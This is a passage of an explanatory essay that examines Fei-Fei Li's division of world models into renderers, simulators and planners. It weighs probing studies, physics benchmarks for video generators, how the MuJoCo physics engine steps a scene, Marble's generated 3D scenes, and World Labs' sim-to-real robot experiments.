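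*PAN 2* (2026) describes an experiment that depends on this separation. The researchers gave world models complete plans to simulate in one go, without choosing or revising anything. Their own model, PAN 2, simulated 75.1% of individual steps correctly but only 34.0% of whole plans, since a single wrong step spoils a plan. That was still the best result for whole plans among the models they studied. An agent cannot rely on a model to compare long plans if the model usually gets a step wrong along the way. A test that only measured how often a combined system reached its goal would not have shown this weakness.

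The objection is much stronger for some planners than for others. Li lists three kinds: vision-language-action models, model-based systems and world action models. A model-based system contains a world model in the old sense and uses it to choose actions. A world action model predicts what will happen and what the robot should do together, so the Shanghai team places it across the planner and simulator functions. But a plain vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs motor commands. It still counts as a world model under Li's definition, even though it need not predict anything about the world.

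Li's best reply is that she is describing how people use the term now, whatever it meant in 1990. Her categories therefore have to follow that usage, even where it is untidy. She presents them as a guide to the different things people call world models, and writes that they "describe most of what is actually shipping today".

The reply works well for renderers, because the term "world model" had already spread to video generators before Li's essay. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a robotics survey, reports that NVIDIA defined world models as systems that learn how an environment behaves and generate videos of it. Other researchers it cites reserved the term for video models that respond to actions, or for models that predict compressed representations.

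It works less well for planners. The survey found that these definitions, though different, agreed on predicting future states, which a system that only chooses actions doesn't do. Li's opening examples of the confusion are a video model, a language model that improvises a game and a physics engine, none of which is a planner. (The language model is hard to place, since it outputs text and Li's renderers output pixels.) Some later papers do adopt all three of her functions. *Physical AI*, from October 2026, sorts world models partly by whether they render observations, simulate states or generate actions. But papers written after a prominent essay may be following it, as the Shanghai team openly does, so they are weak evidence of what the term meant before June.

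Li could also say that the boundary matters little because rendering, simulating and planning draw on the same knowledge. A robot that reliably picks up cups must have learned something about how cups behave. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with sorting models by their output. A policy outputs an action, however much it has learned about cups, and nobody can use it to predict what would happen if the robot did something else.

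The disagreement is partly about words, and Li can use "world model" for the whole family as long as readers know what she means. But her usage affects how her prediction of a unified world model sounds. In the older vocabulary, a system that predicts the world and also chooses what to do in it is an agent with a world model inside, which is what Sutton built for his maze.

### Rival definitions

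In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) stay close to the older usage. They say a world model's main goal is "simulating all actionable possibilities of the real world for purposeful reasoning and acting". As Turing Post summarises their scheme, the agent forms a belief about the state from its observations, then uses the world model for thought experiments before it acts. The agent still chooses the action. A video generator that ignores actions would fall short of their goal, however good it looks, while Li would still count it as a world model of the renderer kind. Their definition requires that the agent be able to compare the consequences of different actions. Unlike Li's definition of a simulator, it doesn't require geometry that a person could inspect.

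The Shanghai team accepts Li's taxonomy as useful but objects that it classifies a model's outputs without saying what the model is. One internal model might produce pictures, states or actions depending on the request. Li makes a similar point when she calls the categories "three projections of a single underlying understanding", so the team is mostly asking her to go further. It defines a world model as "a compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world" under limited computing resources. It then adds a second axis for how a model represents the world: as pixels or video, as compressed numbers, or as explicit 3D structure. On these two axes, OpenAI's video model Sora is a renderer that works in video, while Dreamer, a family of agents that practise in imagined scenarios, combines a simulator that works in compressed numbers with a policy. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can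 do all three of Li's jobs in different modes, so the team gives it a range of positions.

The same team wants to reserve "world model" for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how it changes and make testable predictions. The team proposes this rule while discussing whether to stretch the term to cover whole societies, but the rule would also exclude a planner that predicts nothing. The team doesn't mention this, though a few pages earlier it lists planners among the functions of a world model.

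Other researchers sort models by how much they can do. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), which came out two months before Li's essay, has three levels: models that predict locally, models whose simulations are good enough to base decisions on, and models that revise themselves in light of evidence. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has similar levels, rising from plausible to controllable to actionable. These schemes can distinguish between two models that both output states when only one correctly predicts the consequences of a push. Li requires a simulator to be faithful, so she has no name for a bad one. But the levels give little indication of what a model is for, and an architect who needs a floor plan in metres would learn more from Li's categories.

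Even the word "simulator" has no settled meaning. *World Models* (2026), a survey from the same month as Li's essay, finds no accepted definition of a world model. It proposes separating "predictive world models", which forecast the results of actions, from "generative world simulators", which produce realistic images or other sensory data but don't necessarily allow control. These simulators are roughly what Li calls renderers.

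## Renderers: models that output images

Li argues that renderers, the models that output pixels for people to look at, produce scenes that are not coherent on closer inspection, like the city in her drone shot when it is viewed from street level. In the World Labs text, she explains that such a model "carries no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure". Researchers have tested both her complaint and her explanation, and their results support the complaint more than the explanation.

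### How a text-to-video model makes a clip

Most current video generators learn from compressed video, generate a new compressed clip by a method called diffusion, and then decode it into frames. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) follows OpenAI's Sora in using this design for its experiments.

Video models first compress video because it contains so much data. A five-second clip at 16 frames a second and a resolution of 1280 by 720 has 81 frames (counting the starting frame) and about 75 million pixels. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) describes the compressor in three open video models. The compressor encodes the first frame alone and every later group of four frames together, and it shrinks height and width by a factor of eight. The clip becomes 21 compressed frames of 160 by 90 positions, with a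 short list of numbers at each position. The model cuts these frames into patches and processes them all together, so any patch can draw on information from any other.

Diffusion produces the new clip. In training, engineers take the compressed version of a real clip, z₀, and mix it with random noise, ε:

z_t = a·z₀ + b·ε

The values a and b set how much of the clip remains in the mixture. A network receives the mixture and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise or an equivalent quantity, training on a huge number of clips at every level of noise. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it estimates, repeating this over many steps, guided by the user's description. All parts of the clip take shape together. A decoder then turns the clip back into pixels.

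Many models can also start from a picture. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba. At every denoising step, the model receives the picture followed by plain grey frames, along with a mask that marks which frame is real.

The model never receives a building's dimensions or a ball's mass. It is trained only to match video, and a ball that curves slightly when it should roll straight changes few pixels. An error that would ruin an engineering calculation may therefore have very little effect on training.

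### How Genie 3 and RTFM respond to a user

Interactive systems generate video in order, because a model that generates a whole clip at once can't react to a user halfway through it. At each step, the model takes the frames so far and the user's latest input, such as a key press or a camera movement, and generates the next frame or short group of frames, which it adds to the history for the next step.

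Google's Genie 3 and World Labs' RTFM, Li's two examples of interactive renderers, both work like this. Genie 3 starts from a text prompt and lets the user move through the scene at 24 frames a second for a few minutes. RTFM starts from one or more images. It stores the camera's position and direction with every frame, and when it generates a new frame, it looks up earlier ones from nearby positions. RTFM therefore has explicit geometry for the camera, but not for the objects in the scene.

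Researchers can turn an ordinary video model into a streaming one. O'Mahony and colleagues mention CausVid, a method that uses a model that generates whole clips to train a second model that outputs frames in order. The second model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes, so another method, Self Forcing, trains the model on frames it generated itself. The drawback of streaming is that the model can no longer use later frames to determine what happens in earlier ones.

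These systems keep no list of the objects in the scene. If a user turns away from a house, the earlier frames are the only record of it. If the model no longer has access to those frames when the user turns back, it may not generate the same house.

### Whether video models contain 3D information

Explicit geometry is a description that a person or program can read and measure. For example, a program can look up the coordinates of two walls in a collision mesh and calculate the width of the street between them. A video model outputs no coordinates, so Li's sentence is true if this is what she means by "explicit". But the model could still hold three-dimensional information implicitly in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Her sentence is easy to read as the much stronger claim that the model has no such information at all.

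*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement over whether models learn physics by learning to predict video. Proponents argue that a model can't predict the next frame without learning how objects move and that things fall. Sceptics reply that a model can produce realistic video by copying common patterns, and that a model that only observes can't tell causes from correlations.

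Watching a model's videos won't settle this, since a model might contain the right information but use it poorly. Researchers therefore freeze the video model, run a video through it, record the activations, and train a small second network, called a probe, to estimate something like depth from them. The probe has to be small, or it could learn to compute depth itself rather than read it from the activations.

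Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, probed several video generators in this way. Their probe received activations for four frames of a real video. It had to output the 3D position of every visible point, the depth of every pixel, and how the camera had moved. For comparison, they attached the same probe to DINOv2, which processes each image separately, and to Fast3R, which its developers trained specifically to reconstruct 3D scenes. These are the results on a set of large, cluttered scenes called DL3DV:

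| Model under the probe | Trained on 3D data | Error in 3D points | Error in depth | Camera score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| Fast3R | Yes | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | No | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | No | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |

Wan 2.1, an ordinary video generator, beat the 3D specialist Fast3R on every measure. The probe did far worse with DINOv2, so the probe alone can't explain Wan's result. On a second set of videos, which circle single objects, Fast3R did slightly better (a 3D point error of 0.262 against Wan's 0.284), but its training data had included that set. The team also tested Aether, a version of the video model CogVideoX with extra 3D training. Its point error was lower than CogVideoX's on the cluttered scenes and slightly higher on the single objects.

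This is good evidence that video models contain 3D information, but the information is rough. The camera score in the table allows errors of up to 30 degrees. With a limit of 5 degrees, Wan 2.1 scored only 0.136. Huang and colleagues also rescaled every scene to a standard size, so the probe never had to recover a length in metres, which an architect would need. And since they used real footage, their results don't show that the videos a model generates are consistent in 3D. *Gen4U* (2026) reports that depth is easy to read from another frozen video model, and gives what its authors believe is the best depth result from frozen video features on ScanNet, a set of indoor scans.

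Kneifl and colleagues probed for physical quantities instead. They used a physics simulator to make 600 videos of balls rolling, colliding and flying through the air, which gave them the exact speed, momentum and gravity in each. They added noise to the videos, ran them through three models, and tried to estimate each quantity as a weighted sum of the activations. At the highest noise level, where the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the signal, this method did no better than chance on the models' input, but it could already recover a ball's speed and direction from the activations of Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5. Open-Sora 2.0 needed a much cleaner input. Even with very little noise, gravity was much easier to estimate from the activations than from the input, so the models must have been computing it from the motion.

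A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kneifl and colleagues altered the activations along the direction their probe had found for rolling. The model then generated a ball that rolled the other way. This makes it hard to say that the model was only matching surface patterns, at least for this one quantity. The probing studies count against the strong reading of Li's claim. Nobody has shown that video models lack 3D knowledge, and several plainly have some.

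### Tests of physical accuracy

A model can contain information about speed and gravity and still generate a clip that breaks the laws of motion. Kang and colleagues give a precise definition of a clip that obeys them. There must be a series of states, z₁, z₂ and so on, in which each state follows from the last by the laws of physics, and each frame must be a picture of its state:

z_{t+1} = z_t + δ·F(z_t)

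I_t = R(z_t)

F stands for the laws, δ for the time between frames, and R for the process that draws frame I_t. F corresponds to the POMDP's transition rule and R to its observation rule. A video model receives only the frames and has to learn F from them.

To test whether models learn it, the team trained their own on simulated videos of coloured balls. Each model saw three frames and had to continue the clip. For a ball moving at constant speed, the best-trained model had a velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within its training range. That is almost perfect, since the measuring method itself had an error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, and neither more data nor a bigger model reliably reduced it.

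The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a law. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. Another, trained on red balls and blue squares, could turn a red square into a ball, because colour had more influence than shape. The models did better at combining familiar things in new ways. In videos where several objects fell and collided, more varied training data cut the share of implausible clips from 67% to 10%.

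Kang and colleagues used flat shapes and models with at most 456 million parameters, while the larger version of Wan 2.2 has 14 billion and was trained on real video. Their study shows that a model can fit its training videos almost perfectly without learning the law behind them, but not how often a current commercial model makes mistakes.

The best-known test of whether these models get physics right is Physics-IQ, which Motamed and colleagues built from real experiments. They filmed 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in a gap, twice from each of three angles, for 396 videos. A model receives the opening of a video, or just a single frame, usually with a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome, and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount, and on how closely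 the pixels match. Two real recordings of the same experiment differ slightly, so the researchers set 100% at the score a second real recording would get. The best of the early models scored 29.5%, and the more realistic-looking models were no better at physics.

The test had faults of its own. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, including one that didn't say how fast a ball was rolling. Another 59 videos (some of them the same ones) contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. The team corrected both problems and changed the scoring, so scores on the new version aren't comparable with the old 29.5%. O'Mahony and colleagues list these results from autumn 2026, among others:

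| System | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| K2V with Wan 2.2 (14B) | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

Progress has been quick. The best of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested for their June paper scored 34.8, and FLUX 3 passed 51 by the autumn. The scores probably understate the models' ability, because a clip can lose points for showing a possible outcome that didn't occur. When O'Mahony and colleagues gave the smaller version of Wan 2.2 six frames from the real video, its score rose from 27.7 to 67.4, still well short of 100. Results for commercial services also go out of date. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 and 15.7 the following April.

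K2V, the system at the top of the table, doesn't fit Li's argument well. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicts what should happen over the next five seconds. It then uses an image editor to draw the important moments, and Wan 2.2 fills in the motion between them. This raised Wan 2.2's score from 32.2 to 55.0 without a simulator or any 3D geometry. Li is right that the video model's own physics was weak, but a language model supplied what was missing. The result still isn't reliable. The language model judged a visibly unbalanced stack of blocks to be stable in one scene, and balls sometimes rolled along a curve between the planned moments.

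K2V also illustrates a problem that *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises about video models. When an apple falls in a generated clip, it may be unclear whether the model captured the physics or just followed a prompt that mentioned falling. The descriptions in Physics-IQ omit the outcome for this reason. K2V adds the outcome to the prompt that Wan 2.2 receives, so most of the improvement comes from the language model.

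Results from other 2026 benchmarks also show that visual quality doesn't guarantee accurate physics. In *PVBench* (2026), models generally scored lower on physics than on visual quality and following the prompt, and some of the best-looking models ranked lower on physics. In *Apple-π* (2026), models did worse when a scene involved several physical laws in turn, such as when a ball's speed at the end of a fall determines what happens in the collision that follows. A simulator handles this easily because it stores the speed and uses it to calculate the collision.

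This weakness may be structural. O'Mahony and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a diffusion model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, however many times it repeats denoising. A chain of physical events is a series of dependent steps. If this is the cause, more data or a larger network of the same depth won't fully solve the problem, but planning the events in order, as K2V does, might.

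### Objects that leave the view and return

Li's city falls apart when the viewer goes somewhere new, and the Physics-IQ videos don't test this because their camera doesn't move. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. Each of its 360 clips shows an object as it changes, such as a powder being poured. The camera turns away while the process continues, then turns back. A model receives the first frame, a description and, in most cases, the camera's path. It has to generate the whole sequence, including the object's return in its changed state.

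Tencent's HunyuanWorldPlay scored highest, at 0.582 out of 1, and none of the other nine models reached 0.4. Chen and colleagues ran an object detector on every frame after the camera's return, added up its confidence wherever it found the object, and divided by the number of frames. The score is therefore not the share of objects that came back. If the detector found the object in 70% of the frames with an average confidence of 0.83, the score would be 0.58. Even a real video would score below 1 unless the detector's confidence were 1 in every frame.

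The score can also be too high. The detector looks for something that matches a short description, so it would count a different candle, or one that had stopped burning down, as the original candle's return. A model can also gain points by not following the camera path. LTX-Video got 0.330 largely because it hardly moved the camera, which left the object in view the whole time. Chen and colleagues therefore also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each clip. HunyuanWorldPlay, which did follow the camera path, passed 55.6% of the questions about memory.

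More camera control didn't by itself improve a model's memory. FantasyWorld and LingBot-World both accept an exact camera path. FantasyWorld's frames looked better, but it scored 0.276 for returning objects, against LingBot-World's 0.381. The ten models didn't include Genie 3 or RTFM, so 0.58 doesn't measure the two interactive systems Li names. RTFM looks up earlier frames, which should help with returning objects, at least those that don't change while out of view.

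Later tests found similar failures in other models. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine models on 260 cases and found that their memory kept worsening after the first return. Models that preserved a static scene well didn't necessarily keep track of events off screen. *MBench* (2026) also found that models had trouble keeping objects and layouts stable and handling changes that happened out of sight.

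These failures are consistent with the probing results. Huang and colleagues' probes recovered the shape of real places from footage that showed them. In Li's drone shot, the model generates an imaginary city, and the street-level fronts of many buildings appear in none of the frames. A simulator would store one shape for each building and draw every view from it. A video model generates each new view to fit the existing frames, and many different streets would fit the same aerial shot. Li is right that these models aren't accurate or persistent enough to design a building with, but this is probably because they don't hold the scene fixed from one view to the next, rather than because they lack any information about three-dimensional shape.

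## Simulators: models that output the state of a world

Li looks to simulators for the accuracy that renderers lack. She defines a simulator as a world model that outputs state, a "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful" representation that people and programs can compute on and interact with.

In the World Labs essay, Li has two groups of users in mind, professionals and programs. Architects, designers, filmmakers and game developers need more accuracy than a good-looking picture guarantees. For example, an architect who wants to know whether a wheelchair can turn in a hallway needs the hallway's width in metres. Programs, such as those that control robots and self-driving cars, can train in simulators by trying things that would be dangerous, expensive or impossible in reality. A robot can drop the same simulated cup ten thousand times without breaking a real one.

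The architect can work with a static model of a building, but a robot learning to pour tea needs a simulation in which things move.

### How a physics engine advances a scene

Engineers were simulating scenes with conventional physics engines long before generative AI. Google DeepMind develops MuJoCo, an engine popular with roboticists. Its state consists mainly of the position and velocity of every joint and loose object. MuJoCo stores fixed properties such as mass and friction separately, while Li counts them as part of the state.

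MuJoCo's *Computation* describes how the engine moves a scene forward in short steps. Simplified, each step goes like this:

1. Work out where every object is and which objects touch.
2. Add up the forces from gravity, motors, springs and so on.
3. Calculate the contact forces that stop objects from sinking into one another.
4. Calculate how fast everything accelerates.
5. Update the velocities, then use the new velocities to update the positions.

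The accelerations come from a version of Newton's second law:

M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here a is the acceleration and M describes the objects' mass and how it is distributed. The term c covers gravity and the effects of rotation, τ covers motors, springs and other applied forces, and f stands for the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into the same coordinates as the rest. Finding f is the hard part. After that, the engine can solve for a and take a step of length h:

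v_new = v + h·a

x_new = x + h·v_new

Suppose a cup falls from a table 0.75 metres high. Until it lands, the only force is gravity, so it accelerates downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared. With steps of a tenth of a second, the engine gets these results:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Height in the engine (m) | True height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
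| 0.3 | 2.94 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 3.92 | −0.23 | 0 (landed at 0.39 s) |

By the time the engine detects a contact, the cup is 23 centimetres below the floor. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the cup lands at 0.391 seconds and sinks in by less than two millimetres, but the engine needs 391 steps instead of four. MuJoCo's developers call the step length perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust. Steps that are too long make the simulation unstable, and steps that are too short waste computing time.

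Shorter steps don't remove every error, because the contact forces are approximate too. MuJoCo lets touching objects sink into each other slightly, on the grounds that all real materials give a little, while many other engines treat contact as perfectly hard. MuJoCo's developers describe both methods as "different approximations to physical reality". They also warn that even a tiny difference between two states grows as the simulation runs, especially when objects collide, and that the same is true of the real world. So even an excellent simulator can't predict how a particular handful of dice will land, though it can be faithful in a looser sense, such as by getting the odds right.

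A physics engine also can't create the objects it simulates, so somebody has to supply the shape, mass and friction of each one. This takes more work than it might seem. In MuJoCo, a mug has to be built from several convex pieces (shapes without dents or hollows), because the engine would otherwise treat the mug's hollow as solid.

### How Marble generates a scene

World Labs' Marble automates some of the furnishing. It accepts text, a single picture, a video, or several pictures of different parts of a place, according to World Labs' *Marble* (2025). Users can also build a rough layout of boxes and planes in a tool called Chisel. This layout is presumably the "spatial sketch" in Li's essay.

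Marble fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Given one photograph of a kitchen, it has to generate everything behind the camera. A second photograph from the other end of the room leaves less to fill in. Chisel gives the user the most control over the layout. Boxes set the structure and a text prompt sets the style, so a designer can try several styles on the same floor plan.

The most detailed output is a set of Gaussian splats, about two million in a full-size export, according to World Labs. Each splat is a soft blob with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. "Gaussian" refers to the bell curve that describes how the blob fades from its centre. To draw the scene, a program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends their colours from front to back.

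Suppose the line of sight for one pixel passes through a red blob that is 60% opaque at that point, then a blue one that is 90% opaque. The red blob supplies 60% of the pixel's colour and lets 40% through. The blue blob supplies 90% of that, or 36%, and the last 4% comes from whatever lies behind. The blobs stay where they are when the camera moves, so a house is still there when the user turns back to it.

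But a cloud of soft blobs has no definite surface, so a physics engine can't use it to work out where a falling cup should stop. Marble therefore also exports what World Labs calls a "collider mesh", a surface made of 100,000 to 200,000 connected triangles. Each triangle's corners have exact coordinates, so the engine can calculate whether the bottom of the cup has crossed the triangle and which way to push it back.

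The collision mesh is much cruder than the splats. World Labs calls it "low-fidelity" and intends it for coarse physics. If the surfaces in a furnished kitchen add up to 200 square metres, the mesh's 150,000 triangles average about 13 square centimetres each, roughly the size of a large postage stamp. That is detailed enough to keep a box from falling through a worktop, but the mesh could easily fill in the hole in a cup's handle. Users can request finer meshes, with about 600,000 or a million triangles, which take up to an hour to generate.

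### Whether a static scene is a simulator

Marble's splats and meshes describe a place's appearance and shape but leave out much of what Li counts as state, such as the mass of a pan or the motion of a swinging door.

An NVIDIA tutorial shows what a user has to add when loading a kitchen and living room from Marble into Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. A test cube lands properly on a ground plane the user has added, but it "goes through" the splats. The user then imports the collision mesh, lines it up with the splats and hides it, so that objects collide with the mesh while only the splats are visible. After that, a wheeled robot can drive around the kitchen and bump into the counters.

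Fixtures in a Marble kitchen, such as doors and drawers, still can't move. In World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025), the robotics researcher Abhishek Joshi carried out a long task in a Marble kitchen with a remote-controlled robot arm. Marble generated only the room. Joshi imported the robot, pan, boxes, microwave and bin from other tools, and MuJoCo calculated the physics. Hang Yin had a robot arm stack bins in a Marble warehouse, and also added the robot, conveyor belt and boxes by hand. Both researchers planned to try doors and drawers that open in later experiments.

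Li's essay is ambiguous about whether such a scene is a simulator. Her definition joins its criteria with "or", so accurate geometry alone is enough. But her next sentence requires geometry that holds up to inspection, physics that obeys Newton's laws and dynamics that behave as they should. Marble meets the looser standard, as does a laser scan of a church. It meets the stricter one only when combined with a physics engine, which then does the simulating.

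The best argument for the looser reading is that the missing parts of the state often don't matter. A wall doesn't move, and its mass is irrelevant if nothing can knock it over. A robot vacuum cleaner needs little more than a static mesh and a reasonable estimate of the floor's friction. But a robot that fetches milk has to open the fridge door, which can't move in a static mesh.

It would be clearer to call Marble a generator of scenes for simulators. World Labs came close to saying this at the launch, when it named interactivity as an opportunity for future models. It has been less careful elsewhere. On the day it described its collision meshes as low-fidelity, it published the robotics case study, which credits the warehouse's collision mesh with "accurate contact physics".

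### Scarce 3D data

According to Li, internet video is orders of magnitude more plentiful than 3D data that records exact shapes, materials and physical properties. She doesn't give figures, but the shortage is unsurprising because 3D data takes much more work to produce. Anyone with a phone can film a kitchen in a minute, but to make a 3D version for a simulator, somebody has to model each object and enter details such as the weight of the pan and how slippery the floor is.

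Joshi told World Labs that a single high-quality environment can take weeks to build and check. With Marble, he made several usable ones in hours. World Labs says the two researchers spent over 90% less time preparing environments, though that figure comes from the company's case study of its own product.

The shortage is probably worse for physical properties than for shapes. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary video generators learn a good deal of 3D structure without any 3D training data, so more video might help with geometry. But a full carton of milk looks the same as an empty one until somebody lifts it, so developers often need measurements for properties like weight and stiffness. Lightwheel, which makes objects for simulations, tunes them using real-world measurements, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*.

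Developers could also train new models on generated scenes, but those models may learn the earlier model's mistakes.

### Wrong scale and broken surfaces

Li warns that AI-generated geometry can look correct while its surfaces pass through one another or its scale is wrong. Scale is a problem because a picture doesn't determine it. A good photograph of a doll's house can look just like one of a real house.

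Marble's splats come in "arbitrary model units, not meters", according to World Labs' *Frequently asked questions*. With each scene, World Labs supplies a scale factor that converts the coordinates to metres and a second number that puts the floor at height zero. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the user converts by eye, placing a cube one metre wide in the kitchen and enlarging the room until the cabinets and stove look about right, which takes a factor of roughly two.

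Simple physics shows how much an error in scale matters. An object dropped from height d takes this long to land:

t = √(2d/g)

A cup that falls from a 0.75-metre table takes 0.39 seconds to reach the floor when g is 9.81 m/s². If the whole scene is ten times too large and gravity stays the same, the table is 7.5 metres high and the fall takes 1.24 seconds. A robot that learned to catch cups in this scene would close its hand far too late in a real kitchen. The cup is also ten times as wide, deep and high, so it has a thousand times the volume, and at the same density a 300-gram cup would weigh 300 kilograms.

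Anyone would notice an error that large as soon as they put a normal-sized robot in front of the table. Smaller errors are easier to miss but can still do harm. In a scene that is 10% too large, a fall takes only 5% longer, but each object weighs 33% more.

*Mesh export*, a page of World Labs' documentation, lists other faults. The company's high-quality meshes can have holes, uneven surfaces and floating blobs. These occur mostly around thin or complicated structures, glass and mirrors, and in places the input pictures didn't show well. In a simulation, a wheel could drop into a hole in the floor, and a robot could bump into a blob in mid-air.

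Surfaces that pass through each other cause problems once objects can move. If Marble's successor generated a loose mug with its base one centimetre inside the table, the physics engine would treat the overlap as a collision and push the two apart. The mug might jump into the air as soon as the simulation started, even though it looked normal in the picture.

### The cost of combining materials

Most kitchens contain cloth and water as well as hard objects, and Li says simulating them together takes orders of magnitude more computation than simulating one kind of material.

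A rigid mug needs only six numbers to describe its position and orientation, however complicated its shape. A tablecloth modelled as a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 30,000, and any part of it can fold over and touch another part. Engineers also tend to use a different method for each material, and then have to make the methods work together.

NVIDIA's article shows how this works in Newton, an open-source physics engine that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded. In one example, a robot inserts a cable while assembling a refrigerator. A version of MuJoCo simulates the robot, and a separate solver simulates the cable together with stand-ins for the parts of the robot that touch it. In each step, Newton does the following:

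1. It applies to the robot the forces that the cable exerted in the previous step.
2. It moves the robot forward.
3. It copies the robot's new position and velocity to the stand-ins.
4. It moves the cable forward and records the new forces on the stand-ins.

The cable's pull therefore reaches the robot one step late. If the cable is stiff and the steps are long, this delay can make the simulation unstable. Engineers can shorten the steps, but then the computer has to run both solvers more often.

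Better software and hardware are making some simulations faster. NVIDIA reports that its version of MuJoCo runs manipulation tasks 475 times as fast as MJX, an earlier version for graphics chips. That figure is only for the rigid-body solver, though, and NVIDIA still counts cables "among the hardest objects to simulate reliably". Newton also has solvers for cloth, rubber and loose grains, but NVIDIA doesn't mention liquids, which are on Li's list.

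### The sim-to-real gap

A scene can have the right scale and well-formed surfaces and still behave differently from the real one, because its physical properties are partly guesswork. Suppose a robot slides a box across a table and lets go at one metre per second. The box travels another 17 centimetres if the coefficient of friction is 0.3, but only 13 if it is 0.4. A robot that learned to push with the wrong coefficient would miss by four centimetres, enough to leave a box hanging over the edge.

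Besides friction, errors can come from real cameras and robots that differ from their specifications, and from packaging that bends in ways simple models don't capture.

Roboticists can narrow the gap by measuring the real objects and adjusting the simulation until it matches. They can also use domain randomisation, which means training the robot's policy in many versions of the scene, with different friction, lighting and layouts, in the hope that real conditions fall within the range. If the range is too wide, the policy may be too cautious. For example, a policy that must work on both ice and rubber may be needlessly slow on an ordinary table.

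### World Labs' robot experiments

World Labs moved into this area on 21 July 2026, when it announced that it had bought SceniX, a robotics company (World Labs, 2026). SceniX's co-founder Yunzhu Li, an assistant professor at Columbia University, took part in the July discussion by Fei-Fei Li and colleagues. A week after the purchase, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented results from SceniX's method, which the company calls real-to-sim-to-real.

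The team first records a real task, including the robot, its sensors, the objects, the surroundings and some demonstrations. It builds a simulation from the recordings, then has the real and simulated robots carry out the same fixed sequence of movements and compares what happens to the objects. Neither robot can correct itself, so differences between the simulated and real physics should affect the outcome. The team then varies the layout, clutter, lighting, camera angle and physical properties in the simulation, trains a policy on these variations, and transfers it to the real robot.

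World Labs reports five tasks that real robots performed for an hour each without human intervention:

- routing a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms
- sliding, routing, plugging in and unplugging cables
- moving test tubes, which leaves little room for error
- picking markers out of clutter, one at a time
- picking pencils out of a dense pile, one at a time

Cables are a demanding choice because they are hard to simulate. The company says it trained these policies with "zero real-world training data". The policies did learn only in simulation, but the team built the simulations from recordings of the real tasks, including demonstrations, so a customer with a new task would still have to record it first.

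An hour is also a fairly short test. A robot that fails at random, once an hour on average, still has a 37% chance of getting through a given hour without failing. The chance that five such robots would all do so is less than 1%. The five runs are decent evidence that the policies fail less than once an hour on average, unless World Labs picked its best runs from a larger number. They don't show that a robot could work through a week of factory shifts.

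These results support accurate simulation more than generating worlds from a prompt. SceniX's method copies a particular real task and uses whichever modelling techniques that task requires. Marble can generate a kitchen that never existed, so there is no original to check it against. World Labs' later model, *Atlas* (2026), brings the two approaches closer together by helping to build simulations from a few recordings.

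### Ranking policies in simulation

World Labs also wants to use simulations to decide which policies are worth testing on real robots. Its *Generating the World Layer* (2025) argues that real tests are slow, expensive and difficult to reproduce. To help with that decision, a simulation has to rank the policies correctly but doesn't have to predict their exact success rates.

Take three made-up policies with these success rates:

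| Policy | In reality | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 30% |

The simulation underestimates every policy's success rate, A's by 25 percentage points, but a team using it to choose a policy would still correctly pick A. It would be less useful to a factory that wanted to know whether A succeeds at least 75% of the time. And if the simulation had given B 30% and C 45%, the team might have discarded B, the second-best policy, and spent its time on C, the worst.

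In World Labs' experiment, a two-armed robot passed a cube from one hand to the other. The company tested several policies, using copies of each saved at different points in training, called checkpoints. It ran every checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. The cube started inside the area used for training in half of the trials and outside it in the rest. The policies that did better in simulation also did better in reality, and they succeeded and failed in similar places.

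A hundred real trials are plenty to tell A from B. If their true success rates are 80% and 60%, the real test would rank them wrongly less than once in a thousand times. But if the rates were 62% and 60%, it would do so more than a third of the time. The experiment can therefore show that simulation separates good policies from bad ones, but it provides little evidence about whether simulation can separate nearly equal policies, which teams often have to choose between late in training.

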